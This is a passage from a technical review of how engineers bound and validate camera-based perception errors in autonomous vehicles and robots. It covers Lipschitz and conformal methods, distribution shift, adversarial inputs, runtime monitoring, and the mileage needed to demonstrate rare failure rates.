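- δ is the greatest distance between two poses that produce the same image
- L_c limits how fast the image changes as the pose changes
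- L_n limits how fast the network's estimate changes as the image changes.

The reasoning is the same as for the grid of lane positions described earlier, except that the two slopes, L_c and L_n, no longer require a guess about how the real error behaves. The camera's geometry determines L_c, and L_n is a property of the network that engineers can reduce by training it to respond more smoothly.

Suppose the pose is just the lane offset, ε is 5 cm, and δ and η are both 1 cm. The error bound is 17 cm if L_c·L_n is 5, but 1.07 m if it is 50, which is too wide to use. A finer grid would help, but a full pose has six numbers, so halving the spacing takes 64 times as many images.

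The proof has two weak points. First, Santa Cruz and colleagues estimate δ from a sample of poses, and two distant poses outside the sample might share an image. They describe an analytical alternative but don't use it. Second, they treat L_c as finite, which can't strictly be right for black-and-white images because an arbitrarily small movement can flip a pixel.

Both problems look repairable. The distance between two black-and-white images is the square root of the number of pixels that differ. If at most m pixels differ between the image at any pose and the image at the nearest grid pose, the error is at most

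ε + η + L_n·√m

This version needs neither δ nor L_c, and an engineer could get m from the geometry.

Real images also differ from drawn ones, and if up to n pixels differ, the bound grows by L_n·√n. These pixels may form any pattern, so the guarantee doesn't depend on noise being random or evenly spread. Santa Cruz and colleagues state that a large object in front of the sign, or a change in overall lighting, can exceed this allowance. They use a separate filter for other objects in the background.

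To justify a value for n, an engineer could photograph the sign from known poses and count the pixels that differ from the drawing. Santa Cruz and colleagues tested their network on images of a traffic sign taken with an event camera, whose pixels record changes in brightness, and report that its estimates agreed with the bound. This supports the model for those images. But the largest count in a set of photographs comes from a sample, and a worst-case claim needs the largest count over all the photographs the camera could take.

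#### Learned image generators

Some scenes are too complicated to draw from geometry. Katz (2023), in *Safe Machine Learning-Based Perception via Closed-Loop Analysis*, describes work with Corso, Strong and Kochenderfer on an aircraft that steers by camera along a runway. The set of plausible images has no exact definition, so they trained a generative adversarial network to approximate it, in which a generator produces images and a second network is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The generator takes the aircraft's sideways position, its heading and a latent variable that stands for other sources of variation, and outputs a simplified image of 128 pixels.

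They then joined the generator to the control network. The combined network takes a few numbers and outputs a steering angle, so its input is small enough for existing verification tools. With these tools they could check whether the aircraft would ever leave the runway and whether it would stay near the centre. The results cover every image the generator can produce, including many that no camera has taken.

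The ranges of steering angles computed from generated images don't cover a real image that the generator can't produce. Katz checks for this with a recall score, the share of training images that the generator can reproduce to within a given deviation. Suppose every real image were within a distance d of an image generated for the same state. If the control network's output changes by at most L per unit of change in the image, widening every range by L·d at both ends would extend the proof to the real camera.

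Recall on a sample can't establish that every image is within d. If 688 new, independent images were all within d, an engineer could say with 99.9% confidence that at most 1% of images are further away. The worst-case proof would still hold for the combined network, but applying it to the aircraft would depend on this statistical estimate.

#### Lipschitz constants estimated from data

Lipschitz constants seem to remove the need to model images. As in the grid example, a limit L_p on how fast the perception error changes between states lets the errors at sampled states bound the error at the states in between. Chou and colleagues use several bounds of this kind. For their simulated car, they take the largest training error near the planned path and add L_p times the size of the largest gap in the training data. With L_p = 0.024 and a gap of 0.69, this adds only about 0.017.

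The bound depends on L_p, which engineers cannot get directly from the camera. Chou and colleagues estimate it using extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. The underlying theorem describes the forms that the distribution of the maximum can take as samples get larger. If the steepest slopes from many batches of data follow a distribution with a finite upper limit, an engineer can estimate that limit even if no sample has reached it.

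Chou and colleagues say that the result exceeds the true constant with a probability chosen by the user, but only in the limit of infinitely many samples, so no probability is guaranteed with finite data. They must also estimate other constants the same way, such as how strongly the controller reacts to a wrong estimate. If three estimates are independent and each is right with probability 95%, all three are right with probability about 86%.

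The bound is worst-case in form, since it covers every state in the trusted domain, but the evidence for it is statistical. In one respect it is weaker than the sampling methods described earlier. The clean-sample formula gives a valid guarantee after 688 frames whatever the distribution of errors, whereas the extreme-value estimate assumes that the sample is already large enough for the theorem's limit to describe the slopes. If the error had a sharp spike occupying one part in 100,000 of the domain, 250,000 random samples, as many as Chou and colleagues used to train the car's network, would have an 8% chance of missing it.

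They also assume noise-free training images, because L_p might otherwise be infinite. Two photographs taken from the same position in different light can produce different errors at zero distance, which makes the slope infinite unless the state includes light. Adding light, weather and road surface to the state would address this but create much larger gaps in the data.

### Letting the envelope vary with the state

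Defenders of worst-case envelopes can reply that the impossibility argument assumes the same large error everywhere. Suppose a worn marking causes errors of up to 1.2 m when the vehicle is within 20 cm of the right-hand edge, while errors elsewhere are at most 0.3 m. A constant envelope would have to allow 1.2 m throughout the lane, and no controller could use it. With a varying envelope, a report of −0.2 m means the vehicle is either between −0.5 and +0.1 m or in the strip near the edge, between +0.8 and +1 m. These offsets span 1.5 m, which is below the 1.67 m limit, and no other report gives a wider span. If the controller steers as though the vehicle were in the middle of the span, at +0.25 m, the next offset is at most 0.9 m.

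This cautious command makes driving worse on ordinary frames. If the vehicle really is at −0.2 m, the command moves it to −0.54 m, further from the centre, because the command is chosen in case the vehicle is at the opposite edge.

It is often better to avoid places where perception is poor. In one test of *VISION-SLS*, the method that plans a path and a controller together, an overhead camera guided a car through a simulated car park with a nearly opaque patch hiding the middle. The fitted envelope was wide under the patch and narrower elsewhere, and the planner took the car around the patch. A planner that assumed perfect perception drove through it and had wider reachable sets.

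The envelope in this test is a polynomial curve b(x) fitted to the errors r_i at N calibration states. Apart from a term that keeps the coefficients small, the fitting procedure minimizes

Σ b(x_i) + μ·Σ (the amount by which r_i exceeds b(x_i))

The first sum favours a narrow envelope, and the second penalizes errors above it. For a constant envelope b, raising b by a millimetre adds N millimetres to the first sum and reduces the penalty by μ millimetres for each error still above b, so it lowers the total only while more than N/μ errors are above b. With μ = 100, the envelope leaves out about 1% of the calibration errors, however many there are. It contains all of them only if μ is larger than N.

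*VISION-SLS* reports how often the envelope held at 500 randomly chosen states:

| Calibration points | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 | 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States where the envelope held | 91.4% | 92.2% | 97.4% | 99% | 99% |

Coverage of 91.4% from 50 calibration points shows that the procedure needs little data. But 99% coverage still leaves about five of the 500 states outside the envelope, and increasing the calibration set from 500 to 1,500 points did not change the coverage. A fitting procedure that tolerates outliers could produce this result.

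These figures describe a statistical bound, but the proof uses it as a worst-case envelope. If 1% of errors exceeded the envelope, independently of each other, about a quarter of runs along the 30-step planned path would contain at least one such error, and the theorem would not cover those runs. That is far more than the 1.6% of runs in which the car broke a constraint. Either the envelope held more often on the planned path than across the car park, or most of the excess errors did not cause a violation. Some violations may also have had another cause, because the software omitted the allowance that the theorem requires for approximating the car's nonlinear motion by a linear model.

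In a test with a real wheeled robot in an office, a constant envelope covered 99.8% of errors along the path, and all three runs stayed inside the computed sets.

*VISION-SLS* describes its envelope as most reliable near the calibration data. It says that Lipschitz bounds and network verifiers can give rigorous envelopes but typically make the constraints overly conservative or hard to optimize. The method therefore gives up strict validity to get an envelope that a planner can use. It also needs a route around areas where perception is poor. A car can drive around a badly lit patch in a car park, but a lane-keeping car can't avoid a badly lit stretch of its lane.

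### Restricting the permitted conditions

Another reply is to narrow the claim. An envelope only has to hold in the stated conditions, so engineers can exclude conditions in which perception fails, as the aircraft-landing study did with certain kinds of light. Chou and colleagues restrict the states instead, by keeping every planned path inside the trusted domain, and their experiments show how much this restriction matters.

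When the planner used the same error bounds but could leave the domain, the car left its predicted tube in 90 of 150 trials and the quadrotor in 61 of 150. When it had to stay inside the domain, neither vehicle left its tube in any trial. In one of the unrestricted planner's crashes, the plan took the car outside the region covered by the training images. The perception error rose, making the position estimate and then the steering inaccurate.

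In a third test, a robot arm held a rubber duck and had to estimate the duck's orientation to within 0.1 radians. The restricted planner succeeded in all 100 trials and the unrestricted one in 79. In one failure, the arm moved so close to the camera that the duck fell out of the frame. An arm that stayed still succeeded in only seven trials, so the planner had to find better views as well as avoid bad ones.

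A controller can keep the vehicle out of bad states, but it can't control the environment. When a restriction concerns the environment, a monitor has to detect that conditions have changed, and the vehicle needs a safe way to stop. Some of these restrictions are easy to enforce. For example, a computer can calculate the sun's position from the time and place, and keep the vehicle from driving towards a low sun. It can't predict a reflection from a passing lorry this way.

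Engineers also have to find the bad conditions before they can exclude them. If they search by sampling, as in the landing study, they may miss a narrow range of conditions in which the network fails. The samples are then the only evidence that the remaining envelope is valid. A restriction derived from physics, such as a minimum angle between the camera and the sun, depends less on sampling, but it may exclude many hours in which the camera would have worked well.

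### A second estimator with a proved bound

Engineers can also supervise the network instead of proving a bound on its error. Suppose a second, simpler estimator estimates the offset as y₂, with a proved error of at most b₂. The true offset must then lie between y₂ − b₂ and y₂ + b₂. If the network's estimate falls outside this range, the supervisor replaces it with the nearer end of the range, which is closer to the true offset than the original estimate. Either way, the remaining error is at most 2·b₂, the width of the range.

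With b₂ = 0.3 m, the error can't exceed 0.6 m, and the original controller keeps the vehicle within 0.72 m of the centre. A 2 m network error caused by glare no longer invalidates the proof. The method works for any b₂ up to about 0.41 m and requires no knowledge of the network.

The supervised system requires a second estimator that is good enough to steer the vehicle by itself. Steering directly by its estimate, y₂, would keep the vehicle within 0.36 m of the centre, half the distance guaranteed with the network in the loop. In exchange for the weaker guarantee, the engineer gets the network's accuracy on ordinary frames. A stricter supervisor that lets the network's estimate differ from y₂ by at most 0.1 m would limit the error to 0.4 m and keep the vehicle within 0.48 m of the centre, but the network could then correct less of the second estimator's error.

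Proving b₂ is the hard part. The network of Santa Cruz and colleagues is one candidate if the gaps in its proof are repaired, but its bound holds only while the sign is fully in view and few pixels are wrong. If both estimators use the same camera, glare may make both fail at once. Santa Cruz and colleagues also propose a detector that could help. It draws the sign at a grid of poses around the estimated one and rejects the camera's image if no drawing matches it. Their correctness proof covers only exact matches, so a detector that tolerated noisy pixels would need a further argument.

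Glare doesn't affect wheel and motion sensors, but their position errors build up. If the error starts at zero and grows by at most 1 cm per second, b₂ stays below the 0.41 m limit for 41 seconds. After that, the vehicle needs a landmark to correct its position estimate. The engineer then has to prove an error bound for recognizing the landmark, but the bound only has to hold when the vehicle uses the landmark.

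## Whether the sampling assumptions hold in operation

The sampling methods all assume that the next case comes from the same distribution as the sampled ones. Operation can break this assumption, and even the weaker assumption of exchangeability, which conformal prediction needs. Consecutive frames look alike, a new controller takes the vehicle to new places, conditions change with the seasons, and an attacker searches for the most harmful inputs.

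### Frames from the same drive

Suppose a test fleet makes 1,000 drives and records 1,000 frames on each, and none of the million frames has an error above 0.83 m. If the frames were independent, the clean-sample formula would put the violation rate below 0.0007% at 99.9% confidence. But lighting and road markings may change so little within a drive that either all its frames exceed 0.83 m or none do. In that case the fleet has made only 1,000 independent observations, and the upper limit on the violation rate is 0.69%, a thousand times higher.

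Real data lie somewhere between these extremes. If the drives are independent, and r is the correlation between any two frames of the same drive, then N frames estimate the violation rate about as precisely as

N / (1 + (m − 1)·r)

independent frames, where m is the number of frames per drive. For the million frames, this comes to about 91,000 if r is 0.01 and 9,900 if r is 0.1. Longer drives would hardly help. With r at 0.1, no number of frames from these 1,000 drives can be worth more than 10,000 independent ones.

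An engineer can't estimate r from a sample with no violations, because r describes how violations cluster. The safe course is to count drives instead of frames, as Geng and colleagues do when they take one score from each run. This removes the assumption that frames are independent, but still requires the drives to be independent. A thousand drives in the same July week share their weather, and if the camera fails in snow, another thousand drives that week won't reveal it.

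### A new controller

Engineers often measure perception errors to improve the controller, but changing the controller can make the measurements out of date. For example, the lane-keeping vehicle might drive near the lane centre with perception errors that stay within 0.3 m. If the engineers then move its path 0.3 m to the left to allow for those errors when passing parked cars on the right, the camera will view the markings from positions that are rare in the data, and its errors there may be larger.

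*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "chicken-and-egg" problem and studies it in a simulation where a pedestrian moves away from a car. The car plans around a predicted path for the pedestrian, with a margin for prediction error that should be wide enough in 90% of runs. When the margin was set once and kept fixed, the share of runs in which it was wide enough fell to nearly zero, because the pedestrian reacted to the car's new driving.

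A more extreme case appears in a later study by Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates*. The errors here are in a model of the system's motion, but the reasoning carries over to perception. The state x must stay above zero. The model predicts that x changes at the rate u, the command, while the true rate is −(1 + x)·u, so a positive command has the opposite effect to the one predicted. The example runs as follows:

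1. The original controller always applies u = −0.3. This makes x grow, so every run is safe.
2. In 90% of these two-second runs, the model's error never exceeds 1.34.
3. The engineer builds a safety filter that allows for an error of 1.34. It requires a command of at least 1.34 − 0.5·x, which is positive everywhere near the edge.
4. Positive commands push the real system towards zero. Every run now becomes unsafe, and every run breaks the error bound.

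A model that gets the direction of motion wrong is unusually bad. In a less contrived test, a simulated robot crossed a maze of 17 round obstacles, and the bound was again meant to hold in 90% of runs. It held in 66.8% when calibrated once and in 87.2% when recalibrated after each redesign. The robot never hit anything in either case, so the engineers would have lost their guarantee without seeing any accidents.

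#### Limiting the effect of a redesign

In both studies, Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues repair the guarantee by limiting how much a redesign can change the errors. Let r₀ be the margin the current controller allows for, and let q be the error bound measured with that controller. The new margin r has to satisfy

r ≥ q + κ·|r − r₀|

where κ limits how much the largest error in a run can grow per unit change in the margin. If the current margin is 0.80 m, the measured bound is 0.41 m and κ is 0.3, the smallest valid new margin is 0.50 m. Cutting the margin by 0.30 m could increase the errors by 0.09 m, and 0.41 + 0.09 = 0.50. The engineer can then collect new runs and repeat the step.

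With κ = 0.3, the bound held in 99.8% of the maze runs. The method no longer assumes that the old and new runs have the same distribution, but it needs a valid κ. Deriving κ requires Lipschitz constants for the system and the controller, and the derived value grows exponentially with the length of the run. The engineer can also estimate κ from data, but with somewhat less confidence. For a camera, κ would have to account for how fast the perception error can change as the vehicle moves, and Lipschitz-based envelopes have the same difficulty.

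#### A bound for every controller

In *Perceive With Confidence*, Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024) avoid the problem by calibrating on the worst error from any position instead of the errors along a particular path. Their robot has to cross a room without hitting chairs, which a neural network marks with boxes. In each of 400 simulated rooms, they ran the network from 2,000 positions and recorded how far they had to extend the boxes on each side to enclose every visible chair from every position. Each room gave only one score, so the method allows any correlation between errors from nearby positions. Conformal prediction turned the 400 scores into a single extension that, with 99% confidence, is enough in at least 85% of new rooms.

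The bound holds from every position in the room at once, so it no longer depends on the controller. To achieve this, the boxes had to grow by 0.75 m on each side, compared with 0.05 m when Dixit and colleagues averaged over positions instead of taking the worst one. They recover some of the lost space by combining images. In a room where the guarantee holds, the enlarged boxes are correct in every image, so the robot can treat a spot as free once any image shows it to be outside the boxes.

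In 100 new simulated rooms, the robot using the worst-position bound never marked part of a chair as free space and never hit a chair. The version calibrated on averages made this misdetection in 54% of rooms and hit a chair in 14%. When the planner put ten times more weight on progress towards the goal, that version's misdetection rate rose to 64%, although its collision rate fell to 2%. Under the same change, the worst-position version's misdetection rate rose to 2%, within the permitted 15%, and it still had no collisions.

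In a further test in 30 real rooms, a four-legged robot was safe in 90% of them with the worst-position bound but collided in half with the averaged version. These results agree with the 85% guarantee, but 30 rooms are too few to confirm it, since a robot that was safe in only 80% of rooms would do at least as well about one time in eight. The guarantee also did not strictly apply to these rooms, because the calibration rooms were simulated and held one to five chairs, whereas the real ones held four to eight. The results suggest that the wide margin can absorb some change of environment, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

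The method removes the assumption about the controller, at least for the 2,000 positions, but still requires the environments to be independent draws from a single distribution. It also requires the obstacles to be stationary. The equivalent on a road would be to measure the camera's error at many offsets across the lane on each of 1,000 independently chosen stretches and keep the largest error from each stretch. The resulting bound would be worst-case over the vehicle's position and statistical over everything else.

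### Weather, places and cameras

A change of environment can raise the violation rate by a calculable amount if someone can say how large the change is. The total variation distance between two distributions P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event:

TV(P, Q) = max over events A of |P(A) − Q(A)|

Let P be the distribution the engineer sampled, Q the distribution in operation, and A the event that the error exceeds the bound b. If the distance is at most ρ, then

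Q(|v| > b) ≤ P(|v| > b) + ρ

With ρ = 0.1, a bound that 5% of sampled cases exceed could fail in 15% of cases in operation. *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) equivalently defines the distance as the smallest share of cases that one would have to replace to turn P into Q. In the worst case, every replaced case satisfied the bound and every replacement exceeds it, which adds 10 percentage points to the failure rate.

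Realistic changes can come close to this limit. Suppose the engineer sampled only in summer, a tenth of operational drives are in snow, and the camera always fails in snow. If 5% of the other drives still break the bound, the overall rate of violations is 0.9 × 5% + 10% = 14.5%.

A shift of 10% does limited damage to a claim about 5% of cases, but it makes a one-in-a-million claim worthless. A violation rate of one in a million is guaranteed to stay below two in a million only if the shift ρ is at most one in a million. Suppose a new type of roadworks sign confuses the camera and appears on one drive in 500,000. That sign alone can triple the violation rate, yet an engineer who checked 100,000 drives in operation would have an 82% chance of never seeing it. The engineer would need to check about 3.5 million drives for a 99.9% chance of seeing it. If none of those drives broke the bound, the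 engineer could conclude from them alone that the violation rate is below two in a million, and would no longer need the original sample or ρ.

#### Allowing for a shift of limited size

If the engineer assumes a value for ρ, the simplest remedy is to calibrate for a lower violation rate. To guarantee a rate of at most 5% when ρ is 4%, the engineer calibrates for 1%. With the 1,000 frames used earlier, the bound becomes the 991st smallest error instead of the 951st, which might widen it from 0.31 m to 0.45 m. If ρ is 5% or more, no bound can guarantee 5% without further assumptions, because the replaced cases alone could account for all the permitted violations.

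Total variation treats any change to a case as a full replacement. A new camera with slightly different colours changes every image, so the distance can reach its maximum of 1 even if the errors hardly change. Aolaritei and colleagues translate the shift in images into a shift in scores, so that only changes in the errors matter. They also use the Lévy-Prokhorov distance, which allows every case to change slightly and a share ρ of cases to change arbitrarily. In the example, allowing every error to grow by 3 cm in addition to the 4% replacement gives a bound of 0.48 m.

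The approach was tested on three sets of images, including wildlife photographs with a real shift between the calibration and test data. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) adds a version of the guarantee that holds for a particular calibration set instead of on average over many. Both guarantees require the real shift to stay within the chosen limits, so they replace the assumption of no shift with one about its size, which the original calibration data can't confirm.

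#### Reweighting the sample

An engineer who knows how conditions have changed can adjust for the change by reweighting the sampled drives. If 1% of sampled drives took place in snow but 10% of drives in operation do, each snowy drive should count ten times and every other drive about 0.91 times. Each weight is the probability of the condition in operation divided by its probability in the sample, and conformal prediction can use these weights to set the bound. The method assumes that snow affects the camera in the same way in both settings. It also fails if the sample has no snowy drives to reweight.

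Weighting reduces the effective sample size even when the weights are correct. If only ten of 1,000 drives took place in snow and those ten now carry a tenth of the total weight, the usual formula for effective sample size gives about 550 equally weighted drives. For changes more complicated than a known shift in the share of snowy drives, engineers have to estimate the weights, and Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues warn that estimating them can make the bound hold less often than intended.

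*Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (Xu, Xie and Chen, 2025) combines weights with a training method that reduces the Wasserstein distance between calibration and test scores, which is how far the scores in one group would have to move to match the other. On six datasets, this reduced the gap between promised and actual coverage to 3.2%, with prediction sets 37% smaller on average than those of a worst-case method. This is useful progress for ordinary prediction, but in a safety argument, a gap of about three percentage points would be about three times a target of 1%.

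Adaptive conformal methods widen the bound after each violation and narrow it after each success. This keeps the average violation rate near the target over a long period without assuming a limit on the shift or estimating weights. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues consider this time-averaged guarantee undesirable for safe planning, since violations could still cluster in one dangerous hour. The methods also require checking whether each estimate was wrong, which a car in operation can't do for its own position unless it has a second sensor accurate enough to check the first.

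#### Testing whether the old model fits

Peper and colleagues, in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, ask how far new data support the use of an old guarantee. They start with an interval Markov model and build a guarantee from three nested statements:

- With confidence 1 − α, the model's intervals contain the true probabilities of each perception error in the original environment.
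- Any system whose probabilities lie within the intervals is safe with probability at least 1 − β.
- After seeing data from a new environment, the engineer believes with probability 1 − γ that its error probabilities also lie within the intervals.

The third statement is Bayesian. In each region of the state space, the engineer starts by treating all error probabilities as equally likely, then updates this belief using the number of errors in the new data. The belief that the model fits is the share of the updated distribution that lies inside the model's intervals. A smaller α widens the intervals, which makes a new environment more likely to fit but weakens the safety guarantee.

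In the main test, a simulated agent moves towards a target whose position it estimates with random noise. With α at 5%, the proved probability of safety ranged from 69% to 84%, depending on where the agent started. Peper and colleagues then collected 1,000 runs from each of several environments. The belief that the model fitted was between 65% and 78% for four data sets from the original environment, and 0.0000 for ten shifted environments.

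The method detected every shift, but the shifts were severe enough to reduce the agent's success rate from 100% to between 50.5% and 2.5%. The researchers left out smaller shifts because they could not establish whether those environments lay outside the model. The method would be most useful for milder shifts, which are harder to notice without a formal test.

The reported belief is also more favourable than the one the theorem needs. It is the median over all regions, so the model may fit worse in half of them. The safety proof applies only if the new probabilities lie within the intervals in every region the system visits. The method updates each region separately, so the belief that all regions fit is the product of the individual beliefs. Twenty regions at 70% each would give less than 0.1%. Peper and colleagues chose the median because regions with little data make the lowest belief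 unreliable. That is reasonable for detecting a shift, but the median doesn't support the nested guarantee.

Their approach requires independent runs from the new environment, including the true states, instead of assuming that nothing has changed. As with other mixed proofs, counting failures in those runs can give a stronger bound than the proof does. In the original environment, all 1,000 runs succeeded, which puts the success rate above 99.4% at 99% confidence, while the minimum proved from the model for the same system was 58%.

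### Attackers

An attacker chooses inputs deliberately instead of drawing them from a distribution the engineer has sampled. A pattern of paint on the road that makes the network wrong by 2 m may be so unlikely to arise by chance that a billion ordinary drives would miss it, but someone who finds it can paint it anywhere. In the earlier calculation, ρ can then be as large as 1 on the attacked road, where a statistical bound gives no guarantee.

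Adversarially robust conformal prediction, the technique behind the margin rule of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues, restores a guarantee if the attacker can increase any error by at most M. The engineer calibrates as usual and adds M to the bound, so with M = 0.20 m, a calibrated bound of 0.31 m becomes 0.51 m. The violation rate is still statistical, but M is a worst-case bound because it has to hold for every attack.

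Software can sometimes bound a network's response to attacks that change each pixel slightly, and so prove a value for M. Such a proof would not cover paint on the road, which can change many pixels by a large amount. Similarly, a worst-case envelope protects against an attacker only if the attack stays within the stated conditions, so those conditions have to include anything the attacker might put in front of the camera.

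### Correction and monitoring during operation

The system can also respond to bad perception while it is running. A perception contract specifies which outputs a given state allows. Miao and colleagues use the inverse, which gives the states that could have produced the output the controller has just received. The controller then acts as if the vehicle were in the most dangerous of those states. They learned these sets of states from about 5,000 pairs of outputs and true states, collected in 20 kinds of weather.

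The simulated test combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers. The car was safe in all 54 combinations with perfect perception. With the real networks, it was safe in all nine clear-weather cases and in none of the 45 with fog and rain. Correction made 33 cases safe, and trips in those cases took only 2.8% longer on average.

The success rate depended heavily on the controller. Correction worked in all 15 bad-weather cases with one controller, in 12 with another and in only six with the third. Miao and colleagues collected their training data with a safe controller, so the difference may be another case of a controller leading the car into states that are rare in the data. Alternatively, some controllers may tolerate a wrong estimate better than others.

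The theorem guarantees safety if the learned set always contains the true state. On test data, the set contained it 91.2% of the time. The correction therefore replaces the assumption that perception is accurate with the assumption that the learned sets contain the true state, including in weather that the training data may not represent.

The theorem also assumes that a command safe in the most dangerous possible state is safe in all the others. This is plausible for the distance to a car in front, where braking for the shortest possible distance is safe for longer ones too. It can fail for lane position. Suppose the vehicle in the running example could be anywhere from −0.7 to +0.8 m. The most dangerous offset is +0.8 m, and the original controller responds with a command of −0.96. If the vehicle is really at −0.7 m, that command sends it to −1.8 m, far outside the lane.

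A system can also monitor whether its guarantee still applies and retreat if it doesn't. In *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017) gave a small quadrotor a worst-case safety controller based on a learned bound on disturbances. While it flew near the ground, they switched on a fan it had never encountered. The disturbance could drive the quadrotor into the ground without monitoring, but the monitoring software detected that the motion no longer matched the model and moved the quadrotor away from the region where the model had become unreliable.

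This approach allows conditions to change, but it assumes that the system can detect the change in time and reach a safe state. Fisac and colleagues could compare the predicted motion with the actual motion because they assumed that the quadrotor's state was fully observable. When perception is in doubt, the monitor has to check for inconsistencies between sensors or between successive estimates. In the running example, one error of 0.90 m puts the vehicle out of its lane at the next step, so a monitor that needs several frames to detect a problem would respond too late.

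## How rare a failure the evidence can rule out

Even if the samples are independent and exactly representative of operation, their number limits how low a failure rate an engineer can claim. Many safety targets lie far below that limit.

### The rule of three

If n independent trials produce no failures, the clean-sample formula puts a ceiling on the failure rate ε. For small ε, the chance of a clean record, (1 − ε)ⁿ, is very close to e^(−nε). At 95% confidence that chance must be at most one in 20. The natural logarithm of 20 is almost exactly 3, so the ceiling is

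ε ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if a system completes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure probability is about 3/n. Three hundred trials without a failure therefore support a bound of 1%, and a bound of one in a billion requires three billion. At 99.9% confidence, the numerator rises from 3 to 6.9. If there is one failure, the numerator at 95% confidence is 4.7.

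Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite limits of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour for civil airliners and 10⁻¹² failures per hour for a processor on urban trains. They don't consider the airliner limit unreasonable, because even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one-in-ten chance over 30 years of such a failure from one critical system, and each aircraft has many such systems.

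*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), which sets out Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety driving rules, proposes a target of 10⁻⁹ fatalities per hour for self-driving cars. This is a thousandth of the human rate, which the paper puts at roughly one per million hours. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, gives 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles for the United States in 2024, or about 0.36 per million hours at 30 miles per hour.

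Most published perception bounds are meant to hold in 90% to 99% of cases. The aircraft-landing contract was meant to hold for 90% of outputs, and the mountain-car bounds for 95% of runs. The table shows how much failure-free evidence each kind of claim needs at 95% confidence.

| Claim | Clean evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The bound holds on 95% of runs | 59 runs |
| The bound holds on 99% of frames | 299 frames |
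| At most 1.20 fatal crashes per 100 million miles | 250 million miles |
| At most 10⁻⁹ failures per hour | 3 billion hours, or 90 billion miles at 30 miles per hour |

At 30 frames per second, a camera whose error exceeds its bound on 1% of frames does so about 1,080 times an hour. Bounds that hold 95% or 99% of the time are convenient for comparing methods because researchers can test them with a few thousand samples, but these levels are far too low to be a target for a vehicle.

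Few perception errors kill anyone, so the target for perception can be looser than the target for deaths. If at most one excessive error in a thousand leads to a death, perception may exceed its bound once in a million hours, and three million hours without an excessive error are enough to show that it meets that limit. But supporting the one-in-a-thousand figure would take about 3,000 excessive errors without a death, and at one error per million hours, collecting them would take three billion hours again. Engineers can instead cause the errors deliberately in simulation or on a test track, if they assume that artificial errors are as dangerous as real ones.

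### Testing before release

NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated testing times for flight software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight fails on average once every ten billion hours. With 10,000 copies running in parallel, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

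They also considered whether engineers could fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In one program from an earlier experiment, the failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. The extrapolation also assumes that fixes don't introduce new faults. Littlewood and Strigini argue that only a long failure-free run after a fix can justify that assumption. Perception networks are an extreme case of this problem, because retraining can change the output for every image.

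Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion from Bayesian statistics, which treats probability as a degree of belief and updates it with evidence. An observer who starts in complete ignorance and sees t₀ hours without failure should give the system a chance of

t₀/(t₀ + t)

of surviving another t hours. After 1,000 clean hours, the system has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. Even odds of lasting a billion hours take a billion clean hours.

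The best-known calculation for cars is in *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND Corporation, 2016). The US rate at the time was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no worse. This would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. For an 80% chance of showing a real 20% improvement, the same cars would have to drive 11 billion miles, which would take about 500 years.

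*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates rely on the Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection doesn't apply to the 275-million-mile figure, which comes from the clean-sample formula. It matters little for the larger figures because they assume dozens of deaths.

Simulation can provide the test miles, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that validating a simulator is as hard as validating the car. They imagine a simulator that perfectly predicts the accident rate of one driving program. A new version of the program then does something odd once in a hundred million cases, which confuses human drivers, and the simulator doesn't model their reaction. Simulated images can have similar gaps. If a simulator omits a kind of glare that cars meet once in ten million hours, and that glare always causes a crash, the true crash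 rate is at least a hundred times the target, no matter how many miles the car drives in simulation without crashing.

### What fleet mileage supports in 2026

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, the largest test fleet had driven 1.3 million miles. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had covered 271.3 million driverless miles. That is more than the 250 million fatality-free miles needed to show that a fleet matches the 2024 death rate.

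Waymo's summary figures combine fatal crashes with serious-injury crashes, which makes it harder to tell whether any were fatal. If none was fatal, the 95% upper bound is 1.10 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, just below the national figure of 1.20 deaths. One fatal crash would raise the bound to 1.75. The comparison is rough because the national figure counts deaths rather than crashes and includes freeways and rural roads.

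The evidence on serious injuries is much stronger. Waymo reports 55 fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a 95% reduction. This implies about three such crashes where 58 were expected. With three crashes, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate is about 0.029 per million miles, less than a seventh of the human benchmark of 0.21. The gap would still be large if several crashes had gone unrecorded. A commercial fleet has now produced this evidence in service, though Kalra and Paddock were right that a small test fleet could not have done so before release.

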